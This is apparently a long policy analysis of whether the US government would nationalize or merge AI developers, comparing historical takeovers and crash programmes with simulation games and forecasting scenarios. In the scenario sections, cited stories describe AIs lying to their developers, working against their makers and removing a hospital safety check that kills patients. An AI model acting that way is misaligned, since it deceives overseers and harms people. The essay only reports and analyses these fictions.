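The thesis is less accurate about how control grows. Cheng and Katzke describe a government that chooses tools suited to its security goals. But the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic made it harder for the military to use one of the best American models, and the Fable letter, which was meant to restrict foreigners, also cut off every American customer. Control has also loosened at times. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirements in January 2025, the Commerce Department lifted its June restriction after 18 days, and the September accord is less demanding of Anthropic than the June letter was.

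The term "soft nationalization" is also too broad. If it includes every audit, stake and export rule, almost any government activity confirms the thesis. The thesis would clearly fail only if the government seized a developer outright or left developers alone for several years while their models grew more dangerous.

The Cairo Review's account is easier to check because its stages come in a fixed order: visibility, permission, operational integration and, as a last resort, a takeover.

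The American cases do not closely follow the order of visibility, permission and integration. Claude was in use in classified systems, which belongs to the third stage, before officials first blocked a model, which belongs to the second. The government has used the permission power twice, once by letter and once by request, yet visibility, the first stage, still depends mostly on consent. The three are better understood as kinds of control that can grow at the same time.

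The essay dates from the summer of 2026, so cases from September onward are a fairer test of it than the ones it was written to explain. It predicted that the Fable dispute would strengthen the arguments for a formal review process, clearer authority and mandatory reporting. By early December the government had produced a voluntary accord, two task forces and a rule about foreign data centers, but no general law on releases.

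The Cairo Review was more accurate in predicting that control would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. This matters for the response lag because officials can issue improvised orders within hours, as in June, but then have to negotiate the terms and can abandon the orders just as quickly. A merger of developers would need rules that last for months and survive a lawsuit, and the American government has not yet produced any for its AI companies.

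### The comparison with China's crackdown

Some observers now think Washington treats its technology companies much as Beijing treated its own in 2020 and 2021. Interconnect's *The Great American Tech “Crackdown” Is Looking Like China’s*, a June 2026 essay, draws three parallels. OpenAI needed the government's approval for a list of customers before it could release a product. American officials want shares in strategic companies, as Chinese officials do. Amodei published an essay on AI policy two days before the Fable letter, just as Jack Ma gave a speech shortly before regulators halted Ant Group's listing.

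The third comparison is the weakest. Ma attacked the regulators and they summoned him nine days later, so a link is plausible. But Amodei had asked for regulation, and Amazon's report gives officials a separate reason for the letter. Two days is also a short time for several agencies to agree on an unusual use of export law, unless they were already preparing it.

The first comparison is stronger. A private letter with little explanation, followed by talks in which the company makes promises, is close to how Chinese regulators work, and so is a request that OpenAI felt unable to refuse. In both countries, executives have had to guess what officials want and adjust before anyone publishes a rule.

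The American restrictions were much shorter and did the companies less harm. Ant's listing never took place, and its restructuring lasted years. Didi could not register new users for about a year and a half. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, won one of its two lawsuits and sold shares to the public in November. Interconnect says that Chinese entrepreneurs and investors became unwilling to make large commitments unless they were sure the government approved. American investors showed no such reluctance when they bought shares in Anthropic's record listing while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

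Interconnect concedes that no analogy is perfect and that things in the United States are "not that bad yet". It warns about where the country is heading, but one bad month is too little evidence to determine that. The accord is some evidence against the warning because it relies on the companies' consent, though the White House has considered making it binding.

On timing, the United States and China are most alike in their stop orders. Anthropic obeyed the Fable letter within five hours, faster than any Chinese company in the comparable cases is known to have obeyed an order. The speed at which the two governments can halt a release therefore does not support claim (a). If China has an advantage, it is in what officials can do in the months after an order, when an American company can go to court, publish its objections and find new investors while the dispute continues.

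## Earlier takeovers and crash programmes in both countries

Neither government has merged rival AI developers, so evidence of how long a merger takes has to come from other industries. The older American and Chinese cases below are dated well enough to measure how long officials took to act and how long they then waited for a result.

### The American railroads, 1917 to 1920

The railroads are the clearest American example of consolidation, because the government took over competing companies and ran them as one system. In February 1917, two months before the United States entered the First World War, more than 145,000 loaded freight cars were stuck in eastern terminals, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Shippers across the country were short of another 145,000 cars.

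The companies first tried to coordinate voluntarily. In April they formed a Railroads' War Board, partly to avoid a government takeover, as EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* notes. The board cut the car shortage to 33,000 by July, but by early November it was above 148,000 again. Later that month the board ordered railroads east of Chicago to pool their locomotives, cars and terminals. President Wilson explained in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917) that this could not work for long because pooling cost some railroads income and the board had no power to compensate them.

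Wilson ordered the takeover on December 26, and it took effect two days later. Unlike President Truman in the steel seizure, he could rely on a statute Congress had passed, in August 1916. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the system through the railroads' own managers but told them to stop working for their individual companies. The owners received their average income of the previous three years, a little over $1 billion in total.

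The government then sent freight by the fastest route regardless of who owned the track, which the competing railroads had not managed to do. On one stretch in Pennsylvania, Financial History reports, the Baltimore and Ohio moved more than five times its own tracks' capacity by also using those of two other railroads. By November 1918 the car shortage had become a mild surplus. Some of the gain came from cutting passenger service by more than a tenth. The government returned the railroads to their companies on March 1, 1920, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration [USRA]*.

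Officials could pool the railroads' equipment almost immediately because most lines already used the same track gauge, whereas AI developers often use different chips and software.

### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt on August 2, 1939, that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Physicists had already asked the Army and Navy for money and received none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Roosevelt set up a committee in October. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

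The US government restricted information about uranium research long before it decided to build a bomb. In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush took charge of the research and blocked further publication on it. The project sped up only in mid-1941, when a British report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Roosevelt approved production on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. He gave the Army responsibility for construction in June, and Colonel Leslie Groves took command on September 17. The first test took place on July 16, 1945.

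In 1939 and 1940, university laboratories had done most of the research with money from private foundations, so Groves did not have to merge rival companies. The government built new plants and hired contractors such as DuPont. It also paid for several ways of producing bomb material at the same time, because nobody knew which would work. In November 1942 it dropped one of them, the centrifuge, and took the others from research to industrial production without pilot plants.

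### The response to Sputnik, 1957 to 1958

The Soviet Union announced in August 1955 that it would launch a satellite, but the US government did not treat this as an emergency until Sputnik reached orbit on October 4, 1957. On November 8, the Defense Department authorized an Army satellite as a backup to the Navy's troubled Vanguard project, according to NASA's chronology. Eighty-four days later, the Army launched Explorer I on a rocket it had already largely developed.

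Setting up a new space agency took longer. Congress wanted immediate action, but President Eisenhower preferred to go more slowly, according to History of Information's *NASA is Founded*. Eisenhower proposed the agency on April 2, 1958, and it opened on October 1. It started with the staff and laboratories of an existing government research body, according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*. The Army's rocket team did not join until July 1960, 21 months later, even though the Army and the agency were part of the same government.

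### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and in 2008 falling house prices were ruining both companies. The Treasury secretary made a public statement about them on July 11, and on July 30 President Bush signed a law that allowed a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to take them over. It did so on September 6, with the consent of both boards. The agency gained the powers of the companies' managers, directors and shareholders, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. The Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion to keep them solvent, as FHFA-OIG's *FHFA's Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2015) reports.

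The agency had complete authority over two competing companies but did not merge them. It did make them build a shared system for issuing mortgage securities, and both began issuing a common security through it in June 2019, almost eleven years after the takeover.

General Motors asked Congress for help on November 18, 2008. Congress did not agree on a rescue, but President Bush approved loans for GM and Chrysler on December 19. On March 30, 2009, the government forced out GM's chief executive, according to the Associated Press (2013). The government owned no GM shares at the time, but GM could not survive without government loans. GM left bankruptcy on July 10 after 40 days (PBS News Hour, *Timeline*, 2009).

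According to ProPublica's *General Motors*, the government then held 60.8 percent of the company. This was a far larger share than it later took in Intel. It had sold all its stock by the end of 2013, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) puts the final loss at $10.5 billion.

### China's private industry, 1956

China's Communist Party announced in 1953 that it would gradually bring private business under state control, and expected this to take about fifteen years. In autumn 1955 Mao Zedong decided to go much faster. A Party conference that November adopted plans to convert whole industries into joint state-private enterprises. Beijing declared its conversion complete in the second week of January 1956, Shanghai followed within days, and by the end of the year almost no private industry was left.

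Owners could not easily refuse, because the state already controlled the banks, raw materials and most large orders, and a campaign against business owners in 1952 had frightened many of them. The owners received 5 percent a year on the official value of their assets, and many stayed on as managers.

The factories themselves changed much more slowly. In February 1956 the government told converted businesses to keep operating as before for about six months, because officials had not worked out how to reorganize them. That September Chen Yun, who ran economic policy, complained that officials had merged too many small producers and that the quality and variety of goods had suffered.

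### China's atomic bomb, 1955 to 1964

On January 15, 1955, Chinese leaders decided to build nuclear weapons, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States was threatening to use its own. They created a ministry for the nuclear industry in November 1956. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957, withdrew the promise in 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. By then China was in a famine, and in 1961 some leaders wanted to slow the program.

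The Chinese state owned every factory and laboratory its nuclear weapons program needed, but ministries still competed for materials and skilled workers. In November 1962 the leadership set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could give orders to all the ministries. China tested its first bomb 23 months later, on October 16, 1964.

### China's semiconductor fund, from 2014

By 2013 China was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. The government published a plan for the industry in June 2014, and in September it set up a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan in its first phase. (The fund's third phase later supplied the starting capital for China's current AI fund.)

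The money produced some successes. Yangtze Memory, which the Big Fund helped to finance, began mass production of an advanced memory chip in September 2019, five years after the fund opened. But the government had wanted Chinese producers to supply 40 percent of the country's chips by 2020, and the research firm IC Insights estimated their share at about 16 percent. American export controls caused part of the delay, especially after 2019.

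So much public money was available that executives could do well without making a working chip, and several projects went badly wrong. In Wuhan, a chip company with local government backing stopped building its $20 billion factory in 2020 when it ran out of money. Tsinghua Unigroup, Yangtze Memory's parent, defaulted on its bonds the same year. In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators announced a case against the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and in 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

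### The intervals compared

The table counts control from the date when somebody had working authority over the effort, which is often later than the formal order.

| Case | Alarm | Decision | Alarm to decision | Decision to control | Decision to first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: railroads | Car shortage, February 1917 | Proclamation, December 26, 1917 | 10 months | 2 days | 11 months (car surplus) |
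| US: atomic bomb | Einstein's letter, August 2, 1939 | Roosevelt's approval, January 19, 1942 | 2.5 years | 8 months | 3.5 years (first test) |
| US: Army satellite | Sputnik, October 4, 1957 | Authorization, November 8, 1957 | 35 days | None needed | 84 days (Explorer I) |
| US: NASA | Sputnik, October 4, 1957 | Eisenhower's proposal, April 2, 1958 | 6 months | 6 months | 3 years (first American in space) |
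| US: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Treasury statement, July 11, 2008 | New law, July 30, 2008 | 19 days | 38 days | Over 4 years (full-year profits) |
| US: General Motors | Request for aid, November 18, 2008 | Loans, December 19, 2008 | 31 days | 101 days | 203 days (exit from bankruptcy) |
| China: private industry | No single event | Party conference, November 1955 | Unknown | 2 months | Unclear |
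| China: atomic bomb | Taiwan crisis, September 1954 | Leaders' meeting, January 15, 1955 | 4 months | 22 months | 9 years 9 months (first test) |
| China: semiconductors | Cost of imports, 2013 | National plan, June 2014 | About a year | 3 months, for the fund only | 5 years (advanced memory chip) |

### War, financial collapse or a rival

The American government took over the railroads because of war, and it took control of companies in 2008 and 2009 because of financial collapse. It did not act in any of the American cases because a rival government had taken control of its own industry. Wilson mentioned that every other great power in the war already controlled its railroads, but he did so to show that the step was normal. He took it after the companies had failed for ten months to clear the congestion.

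Rivals mattered more in the other two cases. Fear of a German bomb started American uranium research, although Gosling notes that German scientists were hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. On its own, that fear produced only a committee and small grants. The large sums came after the British report and America's entry into the war, which were too close together for their effects to be separated. Sputnik is the best example of a rival triggering a programme, and NASA traces its creation directly to the launch. Washington responded by reorganizing its own laboratories and giving companies more contracts.

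The Cold War is a broader test of claim (b), the prediction that the United States would nationalize its AI developers in response to China. The Soviet state owned its entire aircraft, rocket and nuclear industry, and the United States competed with it for four decades while leaving Boeing and Lockheed privately owned. The main exception was nuclear material, which Congress placed under government ownership in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. In 1954, five years after the first Soviet test, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors.

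These cases suggest that the US government would respond to a Chinese AI breakthrough with new agencies and contracts sooner than with seizures. A financial crisis could give the government control of AI developers even if China did nothing. A developer that could no longer raise money to pay for its compute might accept the government's terms as quickly as GM did.

### Orders and results under Chinese command

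Chinese leaders could give orders quickly. They took over private industry in the largest cities within about two months of the Party conference, which no American president could have done in peacetime. They also made the nuclear decision within months of the alarm, while Roosevelt took two and a half years to approve production.

China still needed almost ten years from the decision to build a nuclear bomb to its first test. Britain, which decided in January 1947, needed less than six, and France, which decided at the end of 1954, needed just over five. Both were democracies with large private industries, but they were also much richer than China, and neither lost its main foreign supplier halfway through. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of resources than of political systems.

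China's hydrogen bomb is better evidence that state command can speed up a programme. An experienced team with first claim on the country's resources tested it only 32 months after China's first atomic test. The same step took more than seven years in the United States and more than eight in France. Chinese physicists had, however, begun the theoretical work years earlier and knew from other countries' tests that such a bomb was possible.

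In both countries, the organizations that produced results fastest already had most of what they needed. For example, the Army already had its rocket in 1957, and the railroads already had their trains. By the same reasoning, either government could use an existing AI model soon after taking control, but would wait much longer for a merged team to train a better one.

### Limits of the comparison

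The table's nine cases are too few for statistics, and they were chosen because they are famous. Such lists tend to omit less successful programs. For example, the American government set up a corporation for synthetic fuels in 1980 and closed it six years later, after it had produced little fuel. China spent the 1970s developing a passenger jet, the Y-10, that never entered airline service. The alarm dates also partly reflect hindsight, because officials in 1939 received many warnings that later turned out to be unimportant.

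Several governments had powers they would lack in an ordinary year. Wilson's statute applied only in time of war. The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented to the takeover because their companies were failing, and a profitable AI developer would not have that reason to agree.

AI companies' assets also differ from those of railroads. A railroad manager who resigned in 1918 left the tracks and locomotives behind, but researchers who leave an AI developer take with them much of what they know about training the next model. Many of the physicists who built the American atomic bomb were refugees from fascism and had strong reasons to join the project. AI researchers may feel no such loyalty to a government that has just taken over their employer.

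Model files have no close equivalent in the older cases. Officials could copy a finished model within hours and leave the company running. But an owner who expected a seizure could just as easily send a copy abroad, and newer models would soon make any copy less valuable.

The other large difference is that AI companies can raise vast sums privately. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). The US government could direct atomic research largely because it was the only customer and paid for nearly everything. It has much less influence over companies that can raise this much from investors.

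### Will AI follow the nuclear path?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for the nuclear path in 2024. He predicted that the American government would take charge of a national project as AI approached superintelligence, because start-ups could not protect such a system from foreign spies or decide alone how the military should use it. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

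Grogan also expects AI to come under state authority, as earlier technologies with military uses did, but he thinks governments will do this by running freely available models on their own computers and developing a separate, classified branch of AI. A government that holds a model's weights does not depend on the developer's terms of use, so it would have little need to own or merge the companies. The argument depends on freely available models being about as good as the best private ones. Evidence against this came later, in 2026, when the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's unreleased Mythos.

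Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison with the atomic bomb. He points out that Nvidia's chips also run video games and medical scanners, and that he recommends them to his family, which nobody would do with a bomb. Huang has an obvious interest in rejecting the comparison because he sells the chips. But he is right that the state was the bomb's only customer, while hundreds of millions of people use AI and would notice if the government took it away.

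The Cairo Review warns more about the effects of comparing AI to nuclear weapons than about the comparison's accuracy. When American executives make the comparison, they strengthen the case for state control at home. Chinese officials, who already assume that American AI companies work closely with Washington, may also take it as a sign of what the American government intends. Each side could then tighten control because it believes the other is building a weapon.

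Barnett and Scher, who oppose an American national project, based their scenario of such a project partly on Aschenbrenner's essay. They concede that a central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They also rate the risk of war as high. In a separate scenario, countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, which is plausible because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and is hard to hide. Groves built his plants in remote places that Germany could not reach, so he never had to plan for such sabotage.

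TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article, points out that the Manhattan Project created a new industry instead of taking over existing companies. It is therefore a poor guide to how Washington would combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The railroads are a closer match. When the government took them over, it had a wartime statute, compatible equipment and managers willing to carry out its orders.

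## What simulation games, written scenarios and forecasts show

No American president has yet had to respond to a Chinese merger of AI developers, but several hundred people have acted out a race between the two countries in simulation games, and a few groups have written detailed scenarios of one. In the games and the best-known scenario, China takes fuller control of its developers than the United States does. The same sources offer much less evidence that American officials would copy a Chinese takeover.

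### How Intelligence Rising works

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published what they describe as the first results from games about the future of AI. They drew on 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

A session usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each turn covers about two years and has several steps:

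1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its AI researchers and other resources among projects. It can keep either choice secret.
3. The facilitator decides the results of all the teams' choices at once, using judgment, dice and each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.
4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

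The research projects follow a chart that shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. The chart ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

### State control in the games

The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team from the start. They often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although nobody had told them to. The American government team spent its early turns trying to win over the American companies, often by offering favorable regulation. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

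Governments usually tried to take more control toward the end of a session. In China this often meant full nationalization, while in the United States it more often meant a public-private partnership or a majority stake in a company's AI division. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the company in an American partnership often kept the final decision on releasing the most advanced AI, while the government provided military protection. American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act. The facilitators think that by then the companies had become too rich and influential for the government to force them.

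State control seemed to help China. In one example, China nationalized Baidu and gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. The facilitators also saw Chinese teams coordinate their developers more successfully. American companies were more likely to finish first when neither government did much. When only the Chinese state was heavily involved, the race was closer, but China still had to overcome the American companies' advantage in talent and was not guaranteed to win.

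The study does not report how often an American takeover followed a Chinese one, the sequence that claim (b) predicts. It reports that the two states competed directly in "a large minority of games" and that this often required nationalization. However, that passage counts public-private partnerships as nationalization, while the study's comparison of the two countries excludes them.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A government that feared a merged Chinese project might therefore try to sabotage that project instead of taking control of its own companies.

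### How much of the result comes from the rules

The game's rules made nationalization harder for the American team. When American players tried it, the facilitator usually required an extra check, such as a dice roll representing opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power representing the company's lawsuit. The study describes no matching check for China. So when a session ended with a nationalized Baidu and a partly public Microsoft, the result partly reflected the facilitators' assumption that nationalization is harder in the United States.

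The assumption is reasonable, because American companies can challenge state control in court, while Chinese companies have little hope of winning such a case. But this means the evidence for claim (a) is the law, and the games add little to it. The three facilitators also handled nationalization somewhat differently from one another. They designed the game and wrote the study themselves, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

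The rules only partly explain the results, because players chose which actions to attempt. No rule made the Chinese teams share a table or stopped American players from attempting a takeover on the first turn. These choices show what the players expected governments to do.

Few of those players were likely to have first-hand knowledge of the Chinese government. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere and eight entirely online. Singapore was the only location in Asia. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI.

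The close cooperation between the Chinese teams therefore mainly reflects well-informed Westerners' ideas about China. The sessions also ended before DeepSeek became famous. A player who runs Tencent in a game has no reason to behave like DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who owns two-thirds of his company.

### What the facilitators could remember

The three facilitators filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 sessions and wrote client reports after about a quarter. For the study, each reread his own notes and listed the patterns he remembered. A colleague who had run none of the sessions then helped them sort their lists into 12 groups.

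This method can show that a pattern was common or striking enough for experienced people to remember, but not how often it occurred. Dramatic events, such as a seizure of Microsoft, are easier to remember than government inaction. The three men had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent accounts would be.

The games can't measure the response lag either. If China took over its developers in March and the United States followed in November, both events could fall in the same two-year turn. "Late" nationalization in the United States means that it came in the last turns, years into the story, not that the takeover itself was slow.

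### Why games might still be useful

Older experiments cited in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) support the method. Both experts and novices were bad at predicting other people's decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other predicted the real decisions much better.

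It is less clear that this advantage carries over to AI. Avin and colleagues tested earlier versions of Intelligence Rising at more than 30 events and found that many players had some idea of what an American president can do but knew much less about running an AI laboratory. Their list of actions that players tried includes regulating, taxing and breaking up technology companies, but not nationalizing them. One session, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in the game's year 2035 with American-style news reports of human-level AI and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars.

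In their 2024 study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments examine nationalization early so that they do not have to improvise it. They think this will be harder in the United States and may require the Defense Production Act or a new law, with safeguards, that a president could use at very short notice. Such a law would shorten the American response lag, and officials could prepare it without waiting for China to act.

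### Aschenbrenner's government project

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials in the Pentagon and Congress to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and the government to have some form of project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials might change their minds in response to developments such as models that could break into critical systems and the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American developers.

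He compared the project to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government. It would not have to be nationalization in the strict sense, since the owners could keep their shares while the government gained the power to direct a merged effort.

Chinese competition is central to Aschenbrenner's essay, but the US government project it predicts does not depend on Beijing merging its companies first. His dates can't yet be judged. By 2026, officials were discussing public ownership and the Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic, but the government had not started such a project by the end of that year.

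### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 in April 2025 with four co-authors affiliated with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The group drew on trends in AI, expert comments and its own war games. AI 2027 presents a single course of events, so readers cannot tell how often governments nationalized companies in the war games.

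In the story, China takes state control of AI before the United States does. The table below is based on the published notes, the summary of the endings and the first half of the text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Date in the story | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | The leader starts to nationalize AI research, and companies begin sharing ideas | OpenBrain is about six months ahead |
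| Late 2026 | Companies share model weights and divide work among their data centers | The Defense Department gives OpenBrain a contract |
| February 2027 | Spies steal OpenBrain's latest model | The president considers nationalization but puts it off |
| August 2027 | DeepCent uses nearly all of the country's AI compute | Officials plan for a transfer of other companies' data centers to OpenBrain |
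| Late 2027 | DeepCent is still a few months behind | In one of two endings, the government combines the leading projects |

In the scenario, Chinese leaders act because they are falling behind. China has too few advanced chips, and hardline officials persuade its leader that he can no longer ignore the race. Even in this scenario, the merger takes time. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the companies at first share only ideas because they are busy finishing existing work. The best researchers come together in one organization over about a year.

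The president also has practical reasons for waiting. His advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract instead. Soon afterwards, China steals the model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but does not take over OpenBrain.

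By August, AI systems are doing most of the research, and the White House prepares in case America's lead shrinks. It could use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the other American developers and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this would be very difficult politically and legally if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by including them.

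They also say that nobody stops the White House because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In the story, only about four months pass between the August plan and AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task. The lawsuits over Anthropic took about half a year to reach judgment, which partly supports their view. But the courts settled the steel seizure of 1952 in less than two months, so an American company would have a chance to stop such a transfer in time.

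The story is a clear example of claim (a), because China starts its merger more than a year before American officials plan one. It is a poor example of claim (b), because American officials first discuss nationalization after a demonstration of OpenBrain's hacking ability, and later steps follow the theft and the sudden acceleration of research.

In the ending where the government combines the leading projects, the immediate cause is also domestic. OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them, and the news leaks, causing a public outcry. The government gives OpenBrain more resources and brings in outside researchers to make its AI safer. American officials hurry because of competition with China, but they are not copying the way China organized its companies.

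### A later story with three American developers

In AI 2027, one American company, OpenBrain, has a long lead. By early 2026 several real companies were close together, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows OpenBrain and two fictional rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Both start 2027 a month behind OpenBrain, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind.

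The American government gains control in stages, and each stage has its own cause:

- In May and June 2027, a NeuroMorph model updates hospital software and removes a safety check, and four patients die. Congress requires developers to give the Energy Department their most advanced models for testing.
- In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against its makers. After a week of tests, the president orders the company to shut it down.
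- In early November, American intelligence finds that DeepCent has moved ahead. The president uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, and a committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of decisions that matter for national security.

These stages closely match testing, a stop order and consolidation. Only consolidation responds to China. It is prompted by the lead of the Chinese developer DeepCent, which came from a stolen American model and not from the Chinese government's merger of its developers.

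In the story, Elaris also absorbs NeuroMorph in October without any government ordering the merger, because both companies are falling behind OpenBrain and distrust its safety practices. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 percent of the combined company, NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes the company's president, and the company chooses Elaris's model as its only flagship. The US president therefore has two large developers to deal with in November instead of three. Private owners could make consolidation easier in either country, particularly where one investor already has shares in several developers.

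Moving compute is much easier in this story than it would be in reality. OpenBrain loses most of its computing power within days, and hundreds of thousands of AI researchers start using it for Elaris. Nobody sues, and the chips and software work together. Human staff matter less because AI systems are already doing most of the research. That could be true in a fast takeoff, and it would make resignations a much smaller obstacle to a merger.

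### Anthropic's two pictures of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) appeared on May 14, about a month before the US government cut off foreign access to the company's models. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models by training on their answers, and American developers are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, the US government does too little, and China stays within a few months of the best American models and adopts AI faster.

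Neither scenario includes a state takeover or a merger of developers. The American government restricts chips, protects its companies' models and helps those companies sell abroad. Chinese authorities promote the use of AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. Anthropic assumes, though, that these authorities could use any Chinese model they wanted. It argues that the Communist Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos if a Chinese developer had built one before an American developer did.

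As evidence, Anthropic points out that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. This is weaker evidence of control than it might seem, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and a military supplier can use them without the company's help.

The paper suggests that a close race could reduce state control in the United States, the opposite of what claim (b) predicts. If Chinese developers were only slightly behind, officials might hesitate to regulate American developers for fear of losing the lead. Anthropic has an interest in these questions, because the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors and leave Anthropic itself in private hands. It therefore has little reason to write a scenario about its own nationalization.

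### What sets off state control

| Source | What China does | What leads to American control | Form of American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Often nationalizes late in the game | Varies; no published count | Usually a partnership |
| *Situational Awareness* | Competes and spies | Dangerous abilities and poor security | A government-led joint project |
| AI 2027 | Starts a merger in mid-2026 because it is behind | Theft, faster research and a disobedient AI | Security staff, then a merger in one ending |
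| Second AI Futures Project story | Takes the lead with a stolen model | Deaths, a disobedient AI and the Chinese lead | Testing, a shutdown and a forced sale of compute |
| Anthropic | Promotes AI and uses companies' models | No takeover | Export controls and protection of models |

In the written scenarios, the American government responds to what Chinese spies steal or to what Chinese models can do. None of the scenarios has it nationalize or merge American developers because China has done the same with its own. A Chinese merger might not produce a better model for many months, so American officials who waited for that model would act much later than officials who responded to the merger itself.

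The written scenarios are not independent of each other either. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI. Barnett and Scher drew on both Aschenbrenner and Amodei for their national-project scenario. The second AI Futures Project story takes its timeline and most of its assumptions from the first. When these writers agree, they may be repeating each other's ideas about how governments behave.

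*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, deliberately varies its assumptions to show how they create different problems for governments, rather than to predict a single outcome. Its five scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. Each scenario has two endings. Separating speed from control is useful because rapid progress does not by itself put all developers under one command.

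### AI 2027's date for China

AI 2027 is the only one of these scenarios that gives a date for a Chinese merger, and the date has passed. In the scenario, the companies are sharing model weights and dividing up their work by December 2026. There was no public evidence that this had happened. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were still releasing separate models, and DeepSeek's founder still had enough votes to block a merger.

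Other observers also saw little sign of a single national race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe China adapting to scarce compute in several ways, including through its work on hardware, open models and data. In AI 2027, China instead responds to the shortage by putting its chips and best researchers in one place.

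China could be keeping a merger secret. Companies could share ideas through a few trusted people without outsiders noticing. China would find it harder to hide later steps in the story, such as moving leading researchers to secure housing beside a nuclear power plant and sending most new chips to a single site. There is therefore strong evidence that the merger had not gone as far as it does in the story, but weaker evidence that no private cooperation had begun.

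The missed date counts against the forecast more than a missed 2027 date would, because *AI 2027* described its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. But that confidence came mainly from trends in compute and test scores, which are poor guides to what Chinese leaders will decide. The scenario also has leaders tightening control when they feel weak, whereas Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment study, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), describes the opposite pattern.

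The real U.S. government acted sooner than the one in the story. OpenBrain's president does little more than sign a defense contract in 2026, whereas real officials cut off access to two models that June. By December, China had done less than it does in the story, and the United States had done more. Neither country had carried out a merger, so the story could still be right that China's comes first.

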